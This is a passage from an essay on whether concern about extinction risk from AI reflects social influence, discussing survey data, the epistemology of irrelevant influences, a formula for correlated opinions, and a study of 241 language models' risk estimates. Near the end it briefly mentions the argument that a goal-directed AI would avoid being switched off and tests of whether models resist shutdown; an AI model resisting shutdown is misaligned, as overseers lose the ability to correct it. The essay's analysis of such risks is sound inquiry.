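The simplest explanation is that researchers and the public answered different questions. A researcher from Shanghai can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still tell a pollster that AI excites her. To find out whether the two groups really disagree, someone would have to put both questions to both groups in the same country.

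The hope and the fear could also come from the same belief, that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Someone who believes this has more reason to expect both a cure for cancer and a catastrophe than someone who thinks AI is mostly hype. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, as in China, more than 80% of people in the Ipsos survey expected profound changes to their lives within a few years. The Asian-educated researchers also expected machines to overtake people sooner than other researchers did. If this explanation is right, people in Asia should give fairly high probabilities of extinction when pollsters ask for them, and India's rising nervousness might be an early sign of this.

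Migration could also matter. Researchers who moved to the West may have met the AI safety community there, and they may already have differed from those who stayed. Comparing Chinese graduates who work in Beijing with their former classmates in California would help separate the effects of upbringing from those of surroundings.

The contrast might also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers' medians were the same everywhere on AI Impacts' more general question about outcomes. "Asia" also covers very different places. In Ipsos's survey, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 32% of Japanese people.

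### How far national differences test whether the concern is parochial

General concern about AI clearly extends well beyond people with ties to Berkeley's AI safety community. Half of Italians and nearly half of Brazilians are mainly concerned. But these figures are little evidence of how many people worry about extinction-level risk.

The Chinese statements are more relevant. They show that the fear of losing control can persuade people who live under a different political system, work for other employers and have no obvious reason to please Californian donors. They are weaker evidence that people keep discovering the danger independently, because the idea could have spread from one country to another.

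Low concern in a country is just as hard to interpret. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, so they may worry less because they know little about it, rather than because they consider Western alarm unfounded. If they become more frightened as they learn more, a supporter of Paul Graham will credit their better understanding and a critic will blame the spread of the community's ideas, and the national averages would fit either explanation.

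A more useful survey would ask people in all of Pew's countries, and in China if possible, how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 and where they first came across the idea. The most interesting respondents would be AI researchers in places like Warsaw or São Paulo who had never read the safety literature. If many of them gave estimates of 10% or more and could explain their reasoning, it would be hard to call the concern a local belief. If only researchers who had read LessWrong did so, that would strengthen the case that the concern is specific to one community, even if its members lived on five continents.

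## Whether a belief's social origin counts against it

Even if strong concern about AI spreads mainly through friends, housemates and reading groups, and most worried people would not have been concerned in different company, they might still be right. Doctors' children tend to trust vaccines because their parents do, and they are right that vaccines work.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists could test the idea regardless of how he got it. Similarly, the fact that many of the people who fear AI share houses in Berkeley doesn't show that AI is safe.

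A belief's origin matters when you have little other evidence for it. If you discover that a thermometer reading 20°C has been stuck there for years, you lose your reason for thinking the room is 20°C, but you don't learn that it is any other temperature. Most people have little other evidence about AI risk, because they rely on what others tell them. They rely on others for nearly everything else too, as Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*.

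What causes a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains his belief and also justifies it. So "You only think that because you read LessWrong" is a serious criticism only if reading LessWrong is a poor way to learn about AI.

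### Cohen's worry about Oxford

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from sentences that are true because of how the world is ("all bachelors are under nine feet tall"). Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since studying there is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

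In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls this kind of factor an irrelevant influence, meaning that it affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same factor can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. For example, a woman's birth in San Francisco has no bearing on whether her views on gay rights are correct, but it does bear on whether her friends' beliefs about her birthplace are.

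The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that if the arguments for the distinction are good, someone in Cohen's position could simply count himself lucky that his education inclined him to accept them. Vavova replies that this reasoning would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you couldn't just assume the belief was true and count yourself lucky to have acquired it.

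Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about whether pets help chronically ill old people, and find the data so convincing that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The researchers then email to say that hidden cues in the video pushed half of the participants towards a particular reading of the data. They won't tell you which half you were in. Remembering how convincing the data looked doesn't help you work it out, because the data would also have looked convincing if the cues had swayed you.

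Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments that led you to it. She rejects a stricter rule that would also require you to revise a belief whenever you lacked independent proof of your own reliability. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, because they would have to set aside everything they could use to judge them.

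### The argument applied to AI risk

Against people who give a high p(doom), the argument goes like this:

1. They give a high estimate because of the company they keep, and would have given a low one in other company.
2. The company people keep has no bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction.
3. If a belief depends on something that has no bearing on its truth, the person who holds it has reason to think it is mistaken.
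4. So these people should lower their estimates.

Some people worried about AI risk before they met anyone in the AI safety community, and others, such as Geoffrey Hinton, came to worry without joining it, so it is hard to know how many people worry because of the company they keep.

People can also get evidence from the company they keep. Medical students come to hold different beliefs about antibiotics than their friends who study law, because their teachers show them trials and infected patients. The main objection to the second premise is that an AI safety reading group may work in the same way. But it may also work more like Vavova's video. Vavova imagines a "guru effect", in which students adopt a charismatic mentor's views, and supposes that it might be stronger in small, concentrated communities. Such an effect would give people in AI safety an independent reason to doubt themselves,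 though she offers it only as a hypothetical.

Applied consistently, the general rule about irrelevant influences would leave people with almost no beliefs, because upbringing, schooling and friends affect nearly everything they believe. Vavova's principle avoids this problem by requiring a specific reason to suspect error. People worried about AI risk have some reasons of this kind, since their community rewards the belief with jobs and friendship and tends to recruit people who already hold it. But the worried experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did, which counts in the belief's favor. On balance, these considerations seem to justify some loss of confidence, but not abandoning the belief.

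Some philosophers offer worried people another defence, which is that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion because people may reasonably weigh simplicity, precedent or explanatory power differently. If so, learning that you would have believed something else among different people doesn't show that you are irrational now. Vavova answers that you could still be violating your own standards, through wishful thinking or a bad memory, and that a rational belief can be false.

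Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion that worried people should lower their estimates. Vavova says only that people should revise "accordingly", which could mean up or down depending on how the influence worked. There is also no neutral estimate to default to. A person who discards her estimate of 20% needs another one, and if she adopts 1% from colleagues in a different department, that estimate has a social origin too.

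White doubts that these worries add anything to ordinary disagreement. As Vavova describes his view, Cohen's real problem is that equally able philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction. Applied to AI, this would mean that once you know experts disagree widely, stories about housemates and salaries give you no further reason for doubt. Vavova disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but the brainwashing would still be a reason to doubt it. Her view seems better here, because when two groups disagree, evidence that one formed its opinion badly helps show which is more likely to be wrong.

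### Elite common sense

People who can't settle a question themselves need a way to decide whom to trust. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their combined standards of reasoning "elite common sense". As a rough guide to who these people are, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

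This is only a starting point, and you may depart from it if you have evidence that the coalition would accept. Beckstead suggests testing an unusual view by trying to convince members of the coalition, which is harder than beating them in an argument. A brilliant creationist could easily out-argue an ordinary teenager about evolution, but the teenager should still believe in it.

Beckstead was thinking partly of his own circle. The people who impress us most often share our blind spots, so if we choose our authorities by personal admiration, we tend to hear our own opinions repeated. He thought trustworthy outsiders would take rationalists and effective altruists more seriously if they knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their more unusual views.

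On AI risk, the answer depends almost entirely on whose opinions you include. Median estimates range from 0.38% among superforecasters to 5% among AI researchers in 2023 and 25% among leaders at the existential-risk summit, and differences between the questions probably don't explain all of that range. How you combine the opinions also matters. The AI researchers' mean was more than three times their median. Beckstead has no settled view on which method to use, though he suspects that straight averages give cranks too much weight.

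Deferring to experts doesn't avoid the problem. Beckstead expects sensible people to defer to physicists about physics. On extinction from AI, they would first have to decide whether the experts are machine-learning researchers, specialists in pathogens or people with good forecasting records, and these groups disagree with each other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the proposal in the comments. He thought it would be more honest to tell people to take their best guess about whom to trust, and he considered leading AI researchers very poorly motivated to think well about AI safety. He gave the example of asking only physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he considered an obvious adjustment to try. Beckstead replied that this would break his rules, because many people wouldn't see accepting many-worlds as a sign of trustworthiness, and that people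 should generally choose their indicators in advance and stick with them.

This is good advice, but indicators chosen in advance can still favour one side. Beckstead argued that trustworthy people tend towards atheism, citing a 1998 survey in which only 7% of members of the US National Academy of Sciences said they believed in God. Yudkowsky asked why scientists, rather than academies of theologians, should count as the elite on that subject. Similarly, someone could insist on forecasting records to get a low estimate of AI risk, or on years spent studying the question to get a high one, and most people would accept either as a sign of trustworthiness.

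Another commenter, the cryptographer Wei Dai, pointed out that a coalition may not hear what specialists really think. Film studios chose Blu-ray discs partly because of a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to last ten years, but someone broke it about a month after the first protected discs came out. Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless, but that the consultants had no reason to tell the studios. If Jacob Coxon was right that senior people at AI companies are calmer in public than in private, outsiders who defer to their public statements will underestimate how worried they are.

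### How much is agreement worth?

Hearing from ten people that a restaurant is good may not impress you if you know that nine of them heard it from the tenth. Statisticians have a simple formula for cases where people's opinions are partly independent.

Suppose *n* people estimate something and you average their answers. If their errors are independent, many cancel, and the variance of the average is 1/*n* of one person's variance. If the errors of each pair have a positive correlation *r*, fewer cancel, and the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of one person's. The average therefore has the same variance as one from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about 3.3 people.

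Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. The formula never gives more than 1/*r*, so a million people with a correlation of 0.3 would also count as only about 3.3 independent people. One person whose errors were independent of theirs would add more than all the extra members, if you gave her opinion its own weight instead of averaging it in with the others.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that their estimates centre on the truth. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If a community attracts people who overestimate danger, their average will be too high however many of them you ask. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.1 makes them equivalent to 9.2 independent people, and a correlation of 0.6 makes them equivalent to 1.7. Nobody can measure the correlation between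 errors about extinction, because that would require knowing the right answer.

A community's agreement with a claim should change an outsider's opinion only slightly if the community would probably believe the claim even if it were false. Suppose you think an alarming claim about AI has a 5% chance of being true, and a certain community has a 90% chance of believing it if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 would be true, and the community would believe 45 of them. It would also believe 570 of the 950 false ones. So 45 of the 615 claims it believed would be true, and learning that the community believes the claim should raise your estimate from 5% to about 7.3%.

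The community's agreement is weak evidence for the claim. It would be evidence against the claim only if the community were more likely to believe it when it was false than when it was true, which would be unusual. So showing that a belief has social causes doesn't show that it is probably wrong.

A person can still have good reason to become less confident after learning about a belief's social causes. If they had assumed that this community would be wrongly alarmed only 10% of the time, its agreement would have raised their estimate from 5% to 32%. If they then learn that the true figure is 60%, their estimate should fall to 7%.

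If the same community looked into the claim and rejected it, that would be stronger evidence. The probability of a rejection is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so your estimate should fall from 5% to 1.3%. People who change their minds against their community's inclination deserve more attention than people who go along with it.

### What 241 language models answered

A study of chatbots gives an especially clear example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in 2023.

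Someone who treated the models' 241 answers as independent would calculate that their average was accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, because the standard deviation was 4.6 points. The usual calculation for the researchers gives about 0.6 points, so the chatbots would look like the better source.

But developers train these models on much of the same text, including articles about surveys of AI experts. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may be an average of what people have written, modified by how developers train models to behave. With a correlation of 1, the formula counts 241 models as one.

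The narrow range doesn't by itself show that the models copied a common source, because models that each answered accurately would also agree. Kauk mentions the possibility that more capable models base their answers partly on knowledge of what they can do, and more expensive models did give higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But price is a rough guide to capability, and an expensive model may just reproduce its sources differently. Researchers could test whether models are copying by training one without published estimates and then asking it the question.

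People also read the same surveys and repeat the same figures. A journalist who has seen "5%" in five articles may think five sources have confirmed it, when all five articles were reporting on the same survey.

### Sceptics and people with no opinion

Everything said so far about worried people also applies to people who dismiss the risk. Suppose a group of machine-learning professors would reject the alarming claim with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true, because worrying about extinction is embarrassing in their departments. Their rejection should lower your estimate from 5% to about 3.4%. If the professors and the worried community formed their opinions separately, hearing from both leaves your estimate at 5%.

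A professor who learns that she dismissed the risk mainly because her supervisor laughed at it has the same problem as Cohen. If she also has good reason to think the laughter made her underestimate the danger, she should raise her estimate. Superforecasters also talk to each other often, so 80 of them may provide far less evidence than 80 independent judges would.

Most people are indifferent to AI risk, and their indifference is very weak evidence about whether the danger is real. If someone would have ignored the subject either way, the fact that she ignores it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Millions of people have never considered extinction from AI, and it is a mistake to count them as having rejected the idea.

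The argument also applies to people who have no opinion. Beckstead noticed that people who said they were suspending judgment about whether anyone could improve the distant future often acted as if the expected effect of trying was very close to zero, which is a strong and precise claim. A voter who says she has no idea whether AI is dangerous, but would never spend a penny on preventing a disaster, is also acting as if she had a fairly confident answer. She may have got that answer from living among people who never mention the subject.

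For many people, the right response to learning that a belief has a social origin is to look further without giving it up. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying and can give people a practical reason to investigate, but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. An effective altruist who got her p(doom) from a reading group could ask a well-informed sceptic what the group had left out.

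### How far people can check for themselves

If you can check an argument yourself, its soundness doesn't depend on who gave it to you. You can work out whether a machine with a goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, regardless of whether you heard the argument from a friend in Berkeley or from a critic mocking it. The accelerationists' claim that delay could lead to preventable deaths is just as easy to check once someone supplies the assumptions.

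The later steps in the argument for AI risk are harder to check. A competent programmer can run some tests of whether AI systems resist being switched off, using models that anyone can download. For the newest models, outsiders have to trust the companies or the few organisations that get access. Hardly anyone knows enough about biology and weapons to judge alone whether a superhuman AI could kill everyone. So a careful reader may verify several steps and still rely on other people for the rest, and for those steps it matters how those people formed their opinions.

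The people someone spends time with also affect which arguments they hear and can check. A student could correctly find ten arguments for worrying about AI reasonable and never see the ten best arguments against it.

People can also make mistakes when they check. The participant in Vavova's experiment had seen the data herself, and that didn't protect her from error. Beckstead's teenager might search the creationist's case honestly and find no flaw, because he doesn't know enough biology. A person's failure to find a mistake is good evidence only if she would probably have found one had it been there.

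Working with an opponent reduces this problem because each side has a reason to look for mistakes the other would miss. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions, such as how quickly the world usually changes.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains the economist Robin Hanson's view that a rational agent should update on the details of how it came to exist, and so on how it got its initial beliefs. A forecaster who had spent years winning tournaments by betting on little change would then have to ask whether that experience was a good guide to superhuman AI. Someone who had grown up on stories about machine takeovers would have to ask the same about the stories. It isn't clear that Hanson is right, and anyone asking the question would have to use some of her existing beliefs to answer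 it.
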